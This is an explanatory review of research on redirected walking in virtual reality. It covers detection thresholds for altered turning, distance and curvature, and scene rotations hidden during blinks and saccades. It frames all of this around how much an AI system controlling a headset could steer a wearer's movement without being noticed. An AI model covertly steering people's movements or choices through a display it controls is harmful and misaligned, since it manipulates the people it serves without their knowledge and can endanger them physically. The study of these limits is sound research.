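# How far AI systems controlling immersive environments can steer human movement without being noticed

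## How a headset links walking to the displayed view, and how that link can be altered

A virtual reality headset blocks the wearer's view of the room and shows each eye a computer-generated image, which it redraws many times a second as the head moves. Everything the wearer learns by sight about where they are, how far they have walked and which way they are facing therefore comes from software. Normally the displayed viewpoint moves and turns exactly as the head does, which is called a one-to-one mapping. A program can change this mapping, for example by adding a small turn to the view at every step. A person trying to walk straight will then walk in a curve across the real floor, and will not notice if the turn is small enough. Computer scientists call this redirected walking, and they developed it to fit large virtual worlds into small rooms.

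The technique also gives whoever controls the display some control over how the wearer moves. That matters more if an AI system chooses what the headset shows, and it raises the question of how much steering a person would fail to notice. Most measurements of this come from laboratory studies in which experimenters set the manipulation in advance, rather than from an AI system pursuing its own goal.

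### From head movement to picture to next step

The link between walking and the displayed view starts with sensors that track the head. *On-Device CPU Scheduling for Sense-React Systems* (2022) examines headset software that uses a camera and a motion sensor, which measures the head's acceleration and turning speed, to work out the head's pose (its position and orientation).

The head keeps moving while an image is being drawn, so the system draws each image for a predicted head position and orientation. Under OpenXR, a headset programming standard published by the industry group Khronos, an application requests the predicted viewpoint for the moment the next image will be displayed. The later it makes the request, the more accurate the prediction. The application places its virtual camera at that viewpoint, draws the scene for each eye and submits the images. *A VR Frame's Life*, by Zhang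 and Palandri, describes the remaining steps on Meta's Quest headsets. A separate program, the compositor, shifts the finished images to match the latest reading of the head's orientation, corrects for lens distortion and sends the result to the display. If the application is late with a new image, the compositor shifts the old one again and reuses it.

Some delay remains despite all this. Warburton, Mon-Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring motion-to-photon latency for sensorimotor experiments with virtual reality systems*, measured it by mounting a hand controller on a rail, hitting it, and filming the controller and screen together at 240 frames a second. *Moculus*, which uses the same method on a virtual reality system for mice, quotes their results as 20.8 milliseconds for the Oculus Rift, 30.8 for the HTC Vive and 38.5 for the Valve Index. Prediction shortens the lag once a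 movement is under way. Even an unaltered headset therefore shows a view that lags slightly behind the wearer's movements, and wearers tolerate it.

The application has a good estimate of where the user's head will be, but its programmer can place the virtual camera somewhere else. Redirection algorithms do this continually. *HCVR Scene Generation* (2026) describes them as updating the headset's position and rotation in the virtual space at every frame.

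The wearer uses what they have just seen to guide their next step. Warren (2021), in *Information Is Where You Find It*, describes an experiment that shows which visual cues people use. As a person walks forward, the scene streams outward from a single point in the direction of travel, a pattern called optic flow. Warren's group shifted that point 10 degrees to the left or right of the direction in which people were actually walking. Under this shift, someone who walks toward where they see the target will follow a curved path, while someone who steers by optic flow will walk straight. People followed the curved path when they saw only a target in the dark. Their paths became straighter as the experimenters added textured surfaces, and were straightest in a forest of poles.

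The finding is contested. *Optic Flow* lists several other experiments in which walkers relied mainly on the visible direction of the target. The dispute matters less for redirected walking, because the same program draws both the target and the flow on the screen.

### What the eyes, the inner ear and the body report

Vision gives rich but ambiguous information about self-motion. Sun, Chen and Zeng (2026) point out in *Decoding self-motion* that movement across the retina may come from the observer, the surroundings or both. For example, a passenger on a stationary train may feel that it is leaving when the neighbouring train moves.

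The balance organs of the inner ear, the vestibular system, respond to the head's real motion. Three semicircular canals detect angular acceleration and signal turning speed to the brain. Two otolith organs detect linear acceleration, including gravity. According to *Perception of body translation amplitude in altered gravity during parabolic flight*, the canals are more sensitive to rapid head movements than to slow ones. A slow, steady turn may therefore be harder to detect.

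Proprioception is the sense of where the limbs and neck are and how they are moving, based on signals from the muscles and joints. During active walking, the brain also has a copy of the commands it has sent to the legs. How much the vestibular system in the inner ear adds is unsettled. *A review of human sensory dynamics* cites one study in which people with vestibular damage detected motion in the dark about as well as people without it, and another in which they did significantly worse in four directions.

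A rough calculation suggests that someone sitting still might well feel the sideways acceleration that redirection produces. A person walking at 1 metre per second round a circle with a radius of 22 metres accelerates sideways at 1²/22 metres per second squared, or about 4.5 centimetres per second squared. The parabolic-flight paper reports a threshold of 1 to 2 centimetres per second squared for horizontal movement in people whom a machine moves passively. A walker's head, though, jolts and sways with every step, which probably masks the acceleration from the inner ear.

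### Why people correct their path

People are poor at walking straight without sight. *Walking straight into circles* (2009) tracked people walking through a large forest and the Sahara and found that they repeatedly went in circles when they could not see the sun. Blindfolded walkers often made circles less than 20 metres across but rarely veered consistently to one side, which counts against explanations such as unequal legs. The paper attributes the circling to small errors in the senses and muscles, which accumulate and shift the walker's sense of straight ahead unless something outside the body corrects it. For someone wearing a headset, the display is the only visible thing that can correct it.

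Suppose a wearer is walking toward a virtual tree and the program turns the virtual camera slightly to the left. The tree slides to the right on the display, as it would if the wearer had accidentally veered left, so they correct by turning a little to the right. The program repeats the turn at each frame and the wearer keeps correcting, so they walk an arc to the right on the real floor while following a straight line in the virtual world. Because a camera turning left makes the scene swing right, the same path can be described in two ways. Steinicke, Bruder and colleagues, in *Estimation of Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking Techniques*, write that the walker curves away from the camera's rotation, while the inventors of the technique wrote that the walker veers with the rotation of the scene.

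The wearer doesn't feel the correction as a turn partly because of visual dominance, the tendency of sight to prevail when it disagrees with the other senses. The usual account, which *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* sets out, is that the brain averages the estimates from the different senses, weighting each in proportion to its reliability, or 1/variance. If the visual estimate of a turn has half the standard deviation of the vestibular one, its variance is a quarter as large and it gets four fifths of the weight. If the two estimates then differ by 5 degrees, the person perceives a turn only 1 degree away from the visual estimate.

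On this account, vision can dominate to a greater or lesser degree. In *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*, people judged how far they had shifted sideways while a visual pattern moved more or less coherently. The weight they gave to vision changed with its reliability. Dim or sparse scenery should therefore make it harder for a program to steer the wearer.

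Averaging makes sense only if both signals describe the same event. Sun and colleagues review the theory that the brain also estimates whether they do. When vision and the inner ear differ slightly, it treats them as two noisy readings of one movement and merges them, but when they differ a lot, it attributes them to separate causes. This would explain why small alterations go unnoticed and large ones feel as though the world is moving. However, most of the experiments used platforms that carried people passively, so there is less evidence about people who are walking, as they are in redirected walking. Sun and colleagues also concede that other ways of combining the senses can produce much of the same behaviour.

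Rothacher, Nguyen and colleagues (2018), in *Visual capture of gait during redirected walking*, tested the idea on people who were actually walking. They measured the detection threshold of 60 volunteers, meaning the strength of manipulation at which a person judges correctly 75 percent of the time when guessing would give 50. They then compared these thresholds with separate tests of reliance on vision. In one test, people tried to set a rod upright inside a tilted frame. Those whom the frame misled more tended to need stronger redirection before they detected it, and this test accounted for 23 percent of the variation in thresholds between people. Two other tests showed the opposite of what the idea predicts. People were better at detecting redirection if they quickly felt themselves spinning when they watched moving stripes, or if their balance improved more when their eyes were open.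 Visual dominance is therefore part of the explanation, but nobody has shown that it is the whole explanation.

### The fire drill of 2001

The method takes its name from *Redirected Walking* (Razzaque, Kohn and Whitton, 2001), a short paper from the University of North Carolina. It addressed a limit of real walking, which feels better in virtual reality than flying or stepping on the spot but confines the virtual world to the area the tracking equipment covers. Michael Moshell and Dan Mapes had tried to make people walk in arcs without noticing at the University of Central Florida in 1994, but gave up because of simulator sickness and poor trackers.

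Eleven people took part in the pilot study, a simulated fire drill in a virtual room about twice the size of the 4-by-10-metre tracked area. They zigzagged through the virtual room to press four buttons on its walls, each eight metres from the last. Each time someone turned to look for the next button, the program exaggerated or reduced the turn shown in the headset until the button lay almost in line with the far wall of the laboratory. It corrected the remaining misalignment by slowly rotating the virtual room while the person walked. As a result, participants walked back and forth along the same strip of floor. They were surprised to learn this, and by the size of the laboratory when they took the headset off.

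This was a small observational study of people doing a task that suited the method, and the result depended on a small difference in the width of the space. In an earlier trial in a space 3 metres wide, every tester either walked into a wall or noticed the rotation. With one more metre of width, almost all of them avoided both.

### Gains

A gain measures how far displayed motion departs from real motion. Most of the evidence concerns three gains, which Steinicke and colleagues defined in their 2010 paper.

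Translation gain is virtual distance divided by real distance. At a gain of 1.25, a person who sees themselves cover 5 metres has walked 5/1.25 = 4 metres. The 2010 paper says that a virtual walk of 5 metres corresponds to 4.3 metres of real walking at a gain of 0.86 and 6.3 metres at a gain of 1.26, but those figures are the virtual distance multiplied by the gain. Dividing, as the paper's own formula requires, gives 5.8 and 4.0 metres. It is better to apply this gain only along the direction of walking, because scaling every movement also magnifies the head's side-to-side sway.

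Rotation gain is the virtual turn divided by the real turn. At a gain of 0.67, a user has to physically turn about 134 degrees (90/0.67) to turn 90 degrees in the virtual scene. The scene seems to rotate with the head at gains below 1 and against it at gains above 1.

**Curvature gain** is 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle a person physically walks while seeing a straight path. With no manipulation, the radius is infinite and the gain is zero. Walking s metres along the circle turns the body by s/r radians, so walking 5 metres at a radius of 22 metres turns it by 5/22 = 0.227 radians, or 13 degrees.

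The walker's sideways error grows much faster than the angle of the turn. Their distance from the line they believe they are on is r(1 − cos(s/r)), where r is the radius of the curved path and s is the distance walked. This comes to 0.57 metres after 5 metres of walking, when the path has turned 13 degrees, and 2.2 metres after 10, so doubling the walk nearly quadruples the error. At 1 metre per second and 72 images a second, the default rate for Quest applications, the program rotates the view by only about 0.036 degrees per image.

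The geometry also limits what curvature can do alone. A full circle of that radius needs a clear space 44 metres across, which no living room has, so programs for ordinary rooms combine curvature with other gains. *Exploring Perception-Based Techniques for Redirected Walking in VR* (Coles, Hmaiti and LaViola, 2025), a survey of 165 papers, also includes bending gains, which tighten or loosen a path that is already curved, and strafing gains, which push the walker diagonally without turning them. When subtle gains are not enough to prevent a collision, the program uses an overt reset. In one common version, it asks the wearer to stop and turn on the spot, and displays a full turn while the body makes half of one, a rotation gain of 2. Coles and colleagues conclude that subtle redirection cannot prevent every collision, so effective systems need resets as well. Even with good covert steering,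 a wearer in a small room will therefore be interrupted from time to time.

### What a program could steer

Redirected walking steers a person's path through the physical room. In the fire drill, participants followed their own route through the virtual building, but it took them to a different place on the laboratory floor than it would have without redirection.

A program could also change how a person moves while they carry on with the same task. Rothacher and colleagues trace this line of research to an experiment by Nielsen more than half a century ago. Participants drew a straight line, and on some trials a mirror showed them the experimenter's hand instead of their own. When that hand drifted to one side, they unknowingly moved their own hand to the other. Similarly, according to *The Untapped Potential of Virtual Reality in Rehabilitation of Balance and Gait*, people walk more slowly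 when the optic flow speeds up and faster when it slows.

Steering which action a person chooses, such as which of two doors they go through, is different from altering how they carry it out. In the experiments described so far, researchers had already set the action, such as walking to a target, pressing the next button or drawing a line, and the manipulation changed only the movements needed to carry it out. Researchers have measured detection thresholds for altered paths and movements because people can notice a mismatch between real and displayed motion. A program that lights one doorway more warmly than another can keep the mapping exactly one-to-one, so there is no gain for which to measure a threshold.

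The two kinds of influence can work together, as they did as early as 2001. While Razzaque and colleagues were developing their program, testers sometimes headed for a real wall. A radio in the virtual room would then play an instruction to stop and look left and right. As they turned their heads, the program rotated the scene, and they walked on in what they reported as the same direction, although they had turned 90 degrees or more. The spoken instruction openly told them what to do, but they did not notice the rotation gain that redirected them. To find out whether a display can shift people's choices without their knowledge, researchers need experiments that record what people decide and include an uninfluenced group for comparison.

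## How much altered movement people fail to detect

Experimenters can turn the gain of an altered path up or down to measure how strong the alteration must be before people can tell. Asking people whether they noticed anything works badly, because their answers reflect caution as well as perception. Some say yes at the slightest doubt, and others only when they are certain. When Steinicke and colleagues first measured thresholds, in 2008, they asked whether one movement was greater than the other "or not", and came to suspect that unsure participants favoured "or not". For their 2010 experiments they switched to a two-alternative forced choice, in which participants must pick one of two answers and may not say "I can't tell".

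### The forced-choice method

The experimenters first choose a set of gains, some below the normal setting and some above. The computer presents each gain several times in random order, so that nobody can predict the next one. After each movement, the participant is asked, for example, whether the virtual movement was smaller or greater than the physical one. The experimenters then plot the share of "smaller" answers for each gain and fit a smooth S-shaped line, called the psychometric curve, to the points. Steinicke and colleagues used the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(ax+b)), where x is the gain and a and b are the numbers that give the best fit.

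At the gain where the curve crosses 50 percent, people say "smaller" as often as "greater", so the two movements seem equal to them. This gain is called the point of subjective equality, and it need not be exactly 1. The detection thresholds lie on either side of it, at 75 percent correct, midway between guessing and a perfect score. Because the logistic curve is symmetrical, both thresholds are the same distance, (ln 3)/a, from that point.

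### The 2010 experiments

Steinicke's participants wore a headset with a diagonal field of view of only 40 degrees, in a darkened room of 10 by 7 metres. City noise played throughout to keep them from orienting themselves by the sounds of the laboratory. Each participant's session took about three hours. According to the paper, each of the three experiments had 12 analysed participants, although the tallies of individual results add up to 13 in the first two. Two of the paper's authors were among the participants.

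In the first experiment, people turned on the spot until a red dot lay straight ahead. The virtual turn was always 90 degrees, while the rotation gain varied from 0.5 to 1.5. The thresholds were 0.67 and 1.24, so people could physically turn between about 73 and 134 degrees without reliably telling whether they had turned more or less than the virtual turn they saw. The second experiment used virtual walks of 5 metres at translation gains from 0.6 to 1.4 and gave thresholds of 0.86 and 1.26.

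In the third experiment, which tested curvature, people walked along a virtual pavement one metre wide. The program did not turn the scene for the first 2 metres, because walkers in an earlier study had strayed off the pavement when the manipulation began at once. Over the next 5 metres it turned the scene by 5, 10, 15, 20 or 30 degrees to one side, and participants then said whether their real path had bent left or right. They were right 75 percent of the time at a curvature gain of 0.045, which corresponds to walking on a circle with a radius of 22 metres.

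Radii are awkward to compare because a smaller radius means a stronger manipulation. In *Rethinking Redirected Walking*, Rietzler, Gugenheimer and colleagues propose using degrees per metre instead, which is how far the body turns for each metre walked. A radius of r metres equals 57.3/r degrees per metre, so a 22-metre radius is about 2.6 degrees per metre.

The mapping that felt neutral to the group differed slightly from one-to-one. The point of subjective equality was 0.96 for rotation and 1.07 for distance, so a real walk of about 4.7 metres felt equal to a virtual one of 5. Some individuals' values were much further from 1. For rotation, one participant's was 0.83 and another's was 1.34, which lies outside the group's thresholds. In the curvature experiment, one person was as likely to answer "left" as "right" when walking a real circle with a radius of about 19 metres, a tighter curve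 than the group's threshold.

This spread affects the thresholds because Steinicke and colleagues fitted their curves to everyone's answers together. Combining people whose midpoints differ produces a flatter curve than a typical participant's, which puts the two thresholds further apart. The published ranges therefore probably overstate what a typical participant missed, while understating what the least sensitive participants missed.

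### Why later studies found higher thresholds

Grechkin, Thomas and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, objected that the 2010 task is not a forced choice as psychologists use the term. In a true forced-choice task, participants experience two alternatives, such as two walks, and say which one contained the manipulation. Steinicke's participants walked once and then answered "left" or "right" to a question that implied there had been a bend. Nguyen (2021), in *Identification of Redirected Walking Thresholds in Immersive Virtual Environments*, found in pilot tests that some people keep choosing the same direction when unsure. If someone defaults to "left", their calculated threshold for leftward bends can be a slight bend to the right.

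Grechkin and colleagues nevertheless kept the left-or-right question for their first experiment, to compare results. They recruited 18 people, with a mean age of 39, through online classified advertisements and gave them a headset with a nominal field of view of 110 degrees. Twelve produced usable data. Their threshold was a radius of 11.6 metres, or 4.9 degrees per metre, nearly twice the 2010 figure. Some participants had consistently swapped "left" and "right", apparently because they judged the bend from the virtual scene, so the experimenters reversed those answers before the analysis.

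In the same experiment, stretching or shrinking the walked distance, with translation gains of 0.75 and 1.4, had no significant effect on the curvature threshold. Grechkin and colleagues conclude that a program can safely combine the two manipulations. But twelve people is a small sample for ruling out an effect, and participants answered a question only about the bend, so they could have noticed the changed speed and had no way to report it.

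In a second experiment, 17 other people were asked "Was your path curved?" An adaptive procedure chose each gain based on their earlier answers. The threshold rose to 8.9 degrees per metre, a radius of 6.4 metres, but this figure is less reliable. The procedure could not test gains above 0.16, and the average result was about 0.156, so many participants must have finished at or near the ceiling. When six of them repeated the test with a higher ceiling, their estimated radius dropped to 5 metres, or 11.5 degrees per metre. A yes-or-no question also makes people who say "no" when unsure seem less sensitive than they are. Grechkin and colleagues also suspect that raising the gain in small steps from trial to trial made participants less sensitive to it.

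The difference between 2.6 and 4.9 degrees per metre is harder to explain, because participants in both studies answered the same question. One possible reason is the display. Coles and colleagues list results by Williams and Peck (2019), who measured rotation thresholds at two fields of view. The range was 0.68 to 1.22 at 40 degrees, almost exactly what Steinicke had found, and 0.67 to 1.44 at 110 degrees. A wider display thus seems to let the program exaggerate a turn more before people notice. It is only a guess that the same holds for curvature, and the two groups also differed in age and background.

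People also detect weaker bends when they walk faster. Neth, Souman and colleagues (2012), in *Velocity-dependent dynamic curvature gain for redirected walking*, found a detection threshold of about 5.7 degrees per metre when people walked at 0.75 metres per second, and a significantly lower one when they walked faster than 1 metre per second. Nguyen, who set the pace with a rhythm in the headphones, found the same effect.

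Rothacher and colleagues made the most careful measurement, using a true forced choice. Each of their 60 participants walked 7.5 metres toward a floating red sphere twice, then picked the walk in which the program had bent the path. A metronome helped them keep to about 1 metre per second. An adaptive procedure called QUEST chose the gains. According to Nguyen, who worked on the same project, QUEST starts by treating every threshold within a set range as equally likely, revises those probabilities after each answer, and next tests the gain that has become the most probable threshold. Everyone completed 160 rounds of two walks, or about 2.4 kilometres. The mean threshold was 6.0 degrees per metre, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5.5 to 6.5. This mean corresponds to a radius of 9.55 metres.

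| Source | Task | Radius (metres) | Degrees per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinicke and colleagues | One walk, "left or right?" | 22.0 | 2.6 |
| Grechkin and colleagues, first experiment | One walk, "left or right?" | 11.6 | 4.9 |
| Neth and colleagues | Slow walking, 0.75 metres per second | about 10 | 5.7 |
| Rothacher and colleagues | Two walks, "which one?" | 9.55 | 6.0 |
| Grechkin and colleagues, second experiment | One walk, "curved or not?" | 6.4 | 8.9 |

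Results vary widely in the survey by Coles and colleagues. Among the curvature thresholds it lists for ordinary forward walking, the lowest is 1.9 degrees per metre, in people with a much stronger than average tendency to avoid sensory stimulation, and the highest is Grechkin's 8.9. (The survey's table swaps Grechkin's two methods, and gives Steinicke's lower rotation limit as 0.64 instead of 0.67.) For distance, the range that people could not reliably tell from normal was 0.73 to 1.10 in a small empty virtual room and 0.91 to 1.22 in a large one. The range was much narrower, 0.94 to 1.10, for people who looked through a remote 360-degree camera. People judged the height of their own jumps very poorly, with a range of 0.09 to 2.16.

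Almost all of this work manipulates what people see. Sound can also redirect a walker, but the findings conflict. A survey by Coles and colleagues reports that in some experiments, sound made little or no difference to rotation thresholds as long as people could see the scene. In others, it widened the range of undetected gains, or redirected people by itself when the picture was missing or noisy or when their task was to follow a sound. The survey's table of thresholds has no entry for sound alone to compare with the visual ones. Sounds from the real room can make redirection easier to notice. People sharing a room with other users were more likely to detect it, partly because they could hear the others, and such sounds are usually easier to hear at home than in a laboratory that plays masking noise.

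### Differences between people, and attempts to calibrate

If thresholds vary so much from person to person, a program set to a wearer's own threshold could steer that person harder, or less noticeably, than one set to an average. Of the perceptual tests that Rothacher and colleagues tried, only the tilted-frame test still predicted thresholds when they combined all the measures in one statistical model. It explains 23 percent of the variation, which would reduce the typical error in guessing a stranger's threshold by only about 12 percent, since √(1 − 0.23) is about 0.88.

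Men detected slightly weaker bends than women, by about 1.3 degrees per metre, but this difference was no longer significant in the full model. Education, sport and video gaming did not predict how weak a bend people could detect. Neither did how straight they walked without sight, how well they could tell whether a series of tones matched their heartbeat, or how much they attended to unpleasant bodily sensations.

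The alternative is to measure each wearer directly, which is slow. *Sensitivity to Redirected Walking Considering Gaze, Posture, and Luminance* (2025) notes that such experiments often take several hours per participant. In *Individualized Calibration of Rotation Gain Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, Hutton, Ziccardi and colleagues (2018) tried to do it in about five minutes. Their participants turned on the spot and said whether the virtual turn matched the real one. A "staircase" procedure raised the gain by 0.1 whenever the person missed the manipulation and lowered it whenever they noticed. A second procedure, PEST, jumped to whichever gain was expected to give the most information, and finished after 18 turns.

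For the same 20 people, the average upper threshold was 1.92 by the staircase procedure (standard deviation 0.30) and 1.56 by PEST (0.23). Hutton and colleagues then checked these results on people walking a short path with a 90-degree turn, a step that most threshold studies omit. The upper gains from PEST went unnoticed 75 percent of the time, those from the staircase only 30 percent, and the population average from earlier research 80 percent. In this study, five minutes of calibration therefore hid the manipulation no better than the population average did, and people noticed the staircase gains far more often. An AI system that watched a wearer for weeks would have far more data, but none of these studies tested that.

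### How 7.5 metres became the usual limit

Many redirected walking systems treat a radius of 7.5 metres, or 7.6 degrees per metre, as the sharpest curve that people fail to notice. *Multi-User Redirected Walking in Separate Physical Spaces for Online VR Scenarios* (2022) describes this value as measured and widely accepted, citing eleven works. But the curve is almost three times as sharp as the 2010 threshold, and sharper than Rothacher's average.

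The 7.5-metre radius goes back at least to *Comparing Four Approaches to Generalized Redirected Walking* (Hodgson and Bachmann, 2013), which compared steering strategies in simulations and with live users. Grechkin and colleagues describe that paper's figure as an informal estimate, accompanied by the observation that no user reported noticing the redirection, which is a much weaker test than a forced choice. *Physical Space Requirements for Redirected Walking* (Azmandian, Grechkin and colleagues, 2015) built on Hodgson and Bachmann's version of a steering algorithm and also set the radius to 7.5 metres, but its walkers were simulated, so it did not test whether people notice. *Effects of Tracking Area Shape and Size on Artificial Potential Field Redirected Walking* (Messinger, Hodgson and Bachmann, 2019) credits its limits of perceptibility, including this radius, to Steinicke's papers of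 2008 and 2010, but those papers reported radii of between 16 and 24 metres.

A similar error affects rotation limits. *Multi-User Redirected Walking in Separate Physical Spaces for Online VR Scenarios* gives the safe range as 0.8 to 1.49. These numbers are the reciprocals of Steinicke's 1.24 and 0.67, so they express real rotation divided by virtual rotation, the inverse of the usual definition of gain. A program that used the usual definition with 1.49 as its maximum would far exceed the measured limit of 1.24.

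The 7.5-metre figure is still defensible. Grechkin and colleagues compared it with their first threshold of 11.6 metres and found no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons. It also saves space, because a full circle then needs a clear area 15 metres across instead of 44. Engineers who want fewer interruptions therefore have a reason to prefer it, and some go beyond it. When an obstacle is close, the program of Messinger and colleagues can turn the scene at up to 15 degrees per second, which is 15 degrees per metre for a user moving at 1 metre per second. They accept that users may notice this, because they consider stopping the user for a reset to be worse. *ARC* (2021), which describes another steering program, acknowledges that there is no consensus on which thresholds to use. "Imperceptible" in an engineering paper may therefore mean only that the program stayed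 within a conventional threshold.

### What a threshold leaves open

People can notice manipulations below even a well-measured detection threshold. Suppose that on each trial a person either perceives the manipulation, with probability d, or perceives nothing and guesses between two answers. The chance of a correct answer is then d + (1 − d)/2. If the threshold is set at 75% correct, d = 0.5, so people detect a gain at the threshold about half the time.

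People also detect some manipulation below the threshold. On a logistic curve, halving the strength of the manipulation lowers correct answers only from 75 to 63 percent, which by the same formula means that people really detect it on about 27 percent of trials. To reduce detection to one trial in twenty, a program would have to use about a tenth of the threshold gain. For Steinicke's curvature result, that gain corresponds to a circle with a radius of about 240 metres.

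These calculations treat perception as all or nothing, which it probably isn't. A person may lean slightly toward the right answer on every trial, enough to beat chance when forced to choose but not enough to suspect anything when no one asks.

Repetition makes a larger difference. Each trial of the 2010 curvature experiment involved 5 metres of altered walking, so a minute's walk at 1 metre per second covers the same distance as 12 trials. If walkers had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing in each trial, only 1 in 4,096 would notice nothing during the minute. Even if the chance were 10 percent, 72 percent of walkers would notice within the minute. On these assumptions, no program could steer anyone for long without being noticed.

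But the trials are not independent. If half the population noticed a certain gain every time and the other half never did, the average detection rate would still be 50 percent per trial, but half of these people would still be unaware after a thousand trials. The large differences between individuals suggest that reality lies somewhere between this split and full independence, so a long-running program could be obvious to some wearers and invisible to others at the same setting.

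One trial also affects the next. Someone who has noticed the steering once will probably start looking for it. But Nguyen cites an experiment in which people became less sensitive to leftward bends after 150 walks with the same leftward gain, although Nguyen's own procedure has to assume that thresholds stay constant. The threshold studies cannot show which effect is stronger, because they measured short, separate walks. Hutton and colleagues had each participant make eight test turns, but published only the overall detection rate, not how many participants completed all eight without noticing.

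### Looking for the manipulation, and minding it

In the forced-choice experiments, participants knew that the program might alter their movements and were asked to detect it. Steinicke and colleagues therefore regard their thresholds as conservative. The University of Hamburg's *Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*, a summary of the same project, says that people who concentrate on detecting manipulations are quite good at it. A wearer absorbed in a game has other things to attend to. Steinicke and colleagues mention an earlier study of theirs in which people noticed a curve with a radius of about 3.3 metres, or 17 degrees per metre, but did not find it overly distracting. (They also give the gain as 0.64, which would mean a radius of 1.6 metres, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) Nguyen had people count down in sevens as they walked and found that their curvature thresholds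 rose significantly. This supports the view that laboratory thresholds understate how much a program could alter movement unnoticed, but measuring the difference would require experiments on people who have not been warned.

People who don't notice redirection may still feel sick from it, and may take the headset off without identifying the cause. Three of Grechkin's first 18 participants dropped out with simulator sickness, as did five of Hutton's 29 recruits. However, both experiments switched abruptly between strong and weak gains, which a system designed to go unnoticed would avoid, and Steinicke's group found no evidence that redirection itself made people ill.

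People can also notice altered movement without objecting to it. Rietzler and colleagues asked participants how natural the walking felt and whether they would accept the gain for moving through virtual reality. Participants detected curvature at 5.2 degrees per metre, in line with the other studies using wide displays. Doubling the gain did not make the walking feel less natural or cause more symptoms of sickness. Participants accepted gains of up to 20 degrees per metre, nearly four times the detection threshold. At that gain, the walking path curves with a radius of 2.9 metres, so someone could walk "straight" forever in a space of about 6 by 6 metres.

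Designers can therefore use stronger redirection openly, but the finding is less reassuring about covert steering. Rietzler's participants were judging a technique for moving around a small space, and their consent to that is little evidence of whether they would accept the same turn for a purpose they did not know. It does suggest that wearers who sense a drift may tolerate it, and those who dismiss it as a quirk of the headset will end up in the same place as if they had felt nothing.

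### How far off course a walker ends up

Small rotations per metre add up over a longer walk. At Steinicke's radius of 22 metres, a walker drifts 0.57 metres sideways after walking 5 metres, and 8.5 metres sideways after walking 20, if the gain stays constant and the walker corrects for it fully. By then the walker faces 52 degrees away from their starting direction.

At the conventional radius of 7.5 metres, a walker has moved 1.6 metres sideways after walking 5 metres. After 20 metres, they have moved 14.2 metres sideways, close to the circle's maximum of 15. They have turned through 153 degrees and are heading almost back the way they came. They are only 3.4 metres forward of where they started, although the display shows them walking 20 metres in a straight line.

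Few people have room for that at home. In a living room with a longest clear walk of 3 metres, the same calculation gives a shift of about 20 centimetres for a 22-metre radius and 59 centimetres for a 7.5-metre radius. The smaller shift could be enough to make someone hit a shin on a coffee table, and the larger one could take them through the wrong side of a doorway.

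## Blinks, distraction and rearranged rooms that hide larger changes

Thresholds for altered walking and turning apply to changes that people could see happening. But headset wearers briefly stop seeing part of the scene when they blink, glance across the room or turn their backs on a door. A program that tracks the head and eyes can wait for such a moment, then rotate the whole view by several degrees or move a wall without showing any motion.

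### Turning the scene during a blink

People blink about 10 to 20 times a minute, and each blink lasts 100 to 400 milliseconds. The eyelid blocks the light, and the brain also suppresses vision from just before the blink until just after it, so people rarely notice the gap. Langbehn (2019), in *Walking in Virtual Reality*, attributes missed changes partly to memory. The raw image of a scene fades from memory within a fraction of a second, and in earlier experiments people detected changes significantly more often after a 40-millisecond interruption than after one of 80 or 160 milliseconds.

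Langbehn measured how large a change a blink can hide. Wearing headsets with eye trackers, sixteen people stood in a virtual living room and blinked on purpose. During the blink the program rotated their view by up to 15 degrees, and then they had to say which way it had turned. The detection threshold was about 5 degrees for turns left or right, 3.5 degrees for a sideways tilt and 2 degrees for a tilt up or down. Another 16 people judged changes of position, with thresholds of about 4 centimetres up or down, 4.5 to the side and almost 9 forwards or backwards.

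At 15 blinks a minute, hidden turns of 5 degrees per blink add up to 75 degrees a minute. Langbehn estimates that this would increase the undetected turning of a walker on a curved path by 43 to 50 percent, assuming that walking 5 metres along Steinicke's threshold curve turns the body by 10.4 degrees. The correct figure is 13 degrees, which reduces the increase to 38 percent. Rothacher's higher threshold of 6 degrees per metre allows a turn of 30 degrees over the same distance, so one blink adds only 17 percent. Blinks are more useful when the wearer walks slowly or stands still, because curvature gain then has little effect, while a blink hides the same turn at any speed.

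Adding blink turns to ordinary redirection might make both easier to notice. To check, Langbehn had five experienced users from the laboratory walk down a virtual corridor ten times each while the program was already bending their path. On each walk, they blinked when they heard each of two beeps, and the program turned the scene by 5 degrees during one of the blinks. They identified the right blink in 25 of 50 trials, as expected from guessing. However, with only 50 trials, the true rate of correct answers could plausibly be as high as about 64 percent, which would mean that people perceived the turn on about a quarter of trials.

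Participants in all these experiments blinked deliberately. Langbehn suggests that natural blinks could hide even larger changes, because people would be thinking about something else. But the program would have missed many natural blinks, because it registered a blink only when the tracker had lost sight of the eye for more than 300 milliseconds, and many natural blinks are shorter. In a test with 120 deliberate blinks, it missed 20 and reported 10 that had not happened. A program that acted on a false detection would turn the scene while the person's eyes were open.

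### Turning the scene while the eyes move

The eyes jump several times a second. Each jump, called a saccade, lasts between 20 and 200 milliseconds, and the brain suppresses vision during it as well. The visual system also seems to assume that the world stayed still during the jump. Bolte and Lappe found, according to Langbehn, that saccades could hide turns of up to 5 degrees and forward or backward shifts of up to 50 centimetres.

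Saccades offer more opportunities than blinks but are harder to use, since the program has to detect the jump, draw a new image and display it before vision returns. Langbehn puts the requirement at about 2,000 eye readings a second. In *Towards Virtual Reality Infinite Walking*, Sun, Patney and colleagues needed only 250 readings a second because they made many small turns instead of one large one. Whenever the gaze moved faster than 180 degrees per second, their program rotated the scene by up to 0.14 degrees per image, or 12.6 degrees per second. None of the six people in a pilot study could detect rotations below that rate.

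In recordings of one person playing two commercial games, the eyes moved that fast during an average of only 11 percent of images in one game and 15 percent in the other. That would allow about 1.4 and 1.9 degrees of hidden turning per second. For someone walking at 1 metre per second, this adds 1.4 to 1.9 degrees per metre to ordinary redirection.

Nine people then searched for coloured balls in a 3.1 by 3.1 metre virtual room, while the program tried to keep them within a real area of 2 by 2 metres. Turns during saccades averaged 164 degrees per 80-second trial. Sun, Patney and colleagues report that using saccades reduced errors by 68.7 percent, but this figure is the rise in an index of effectiveness, which divides the share of straying that redirection prevented by how much the person turned their head. All nine said afterwards, when asked, that they had not noticed any change to the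 camera, as did nine others in a second study. With 18 people, this result could still occur if as many as 15 percent of users would notice a change.

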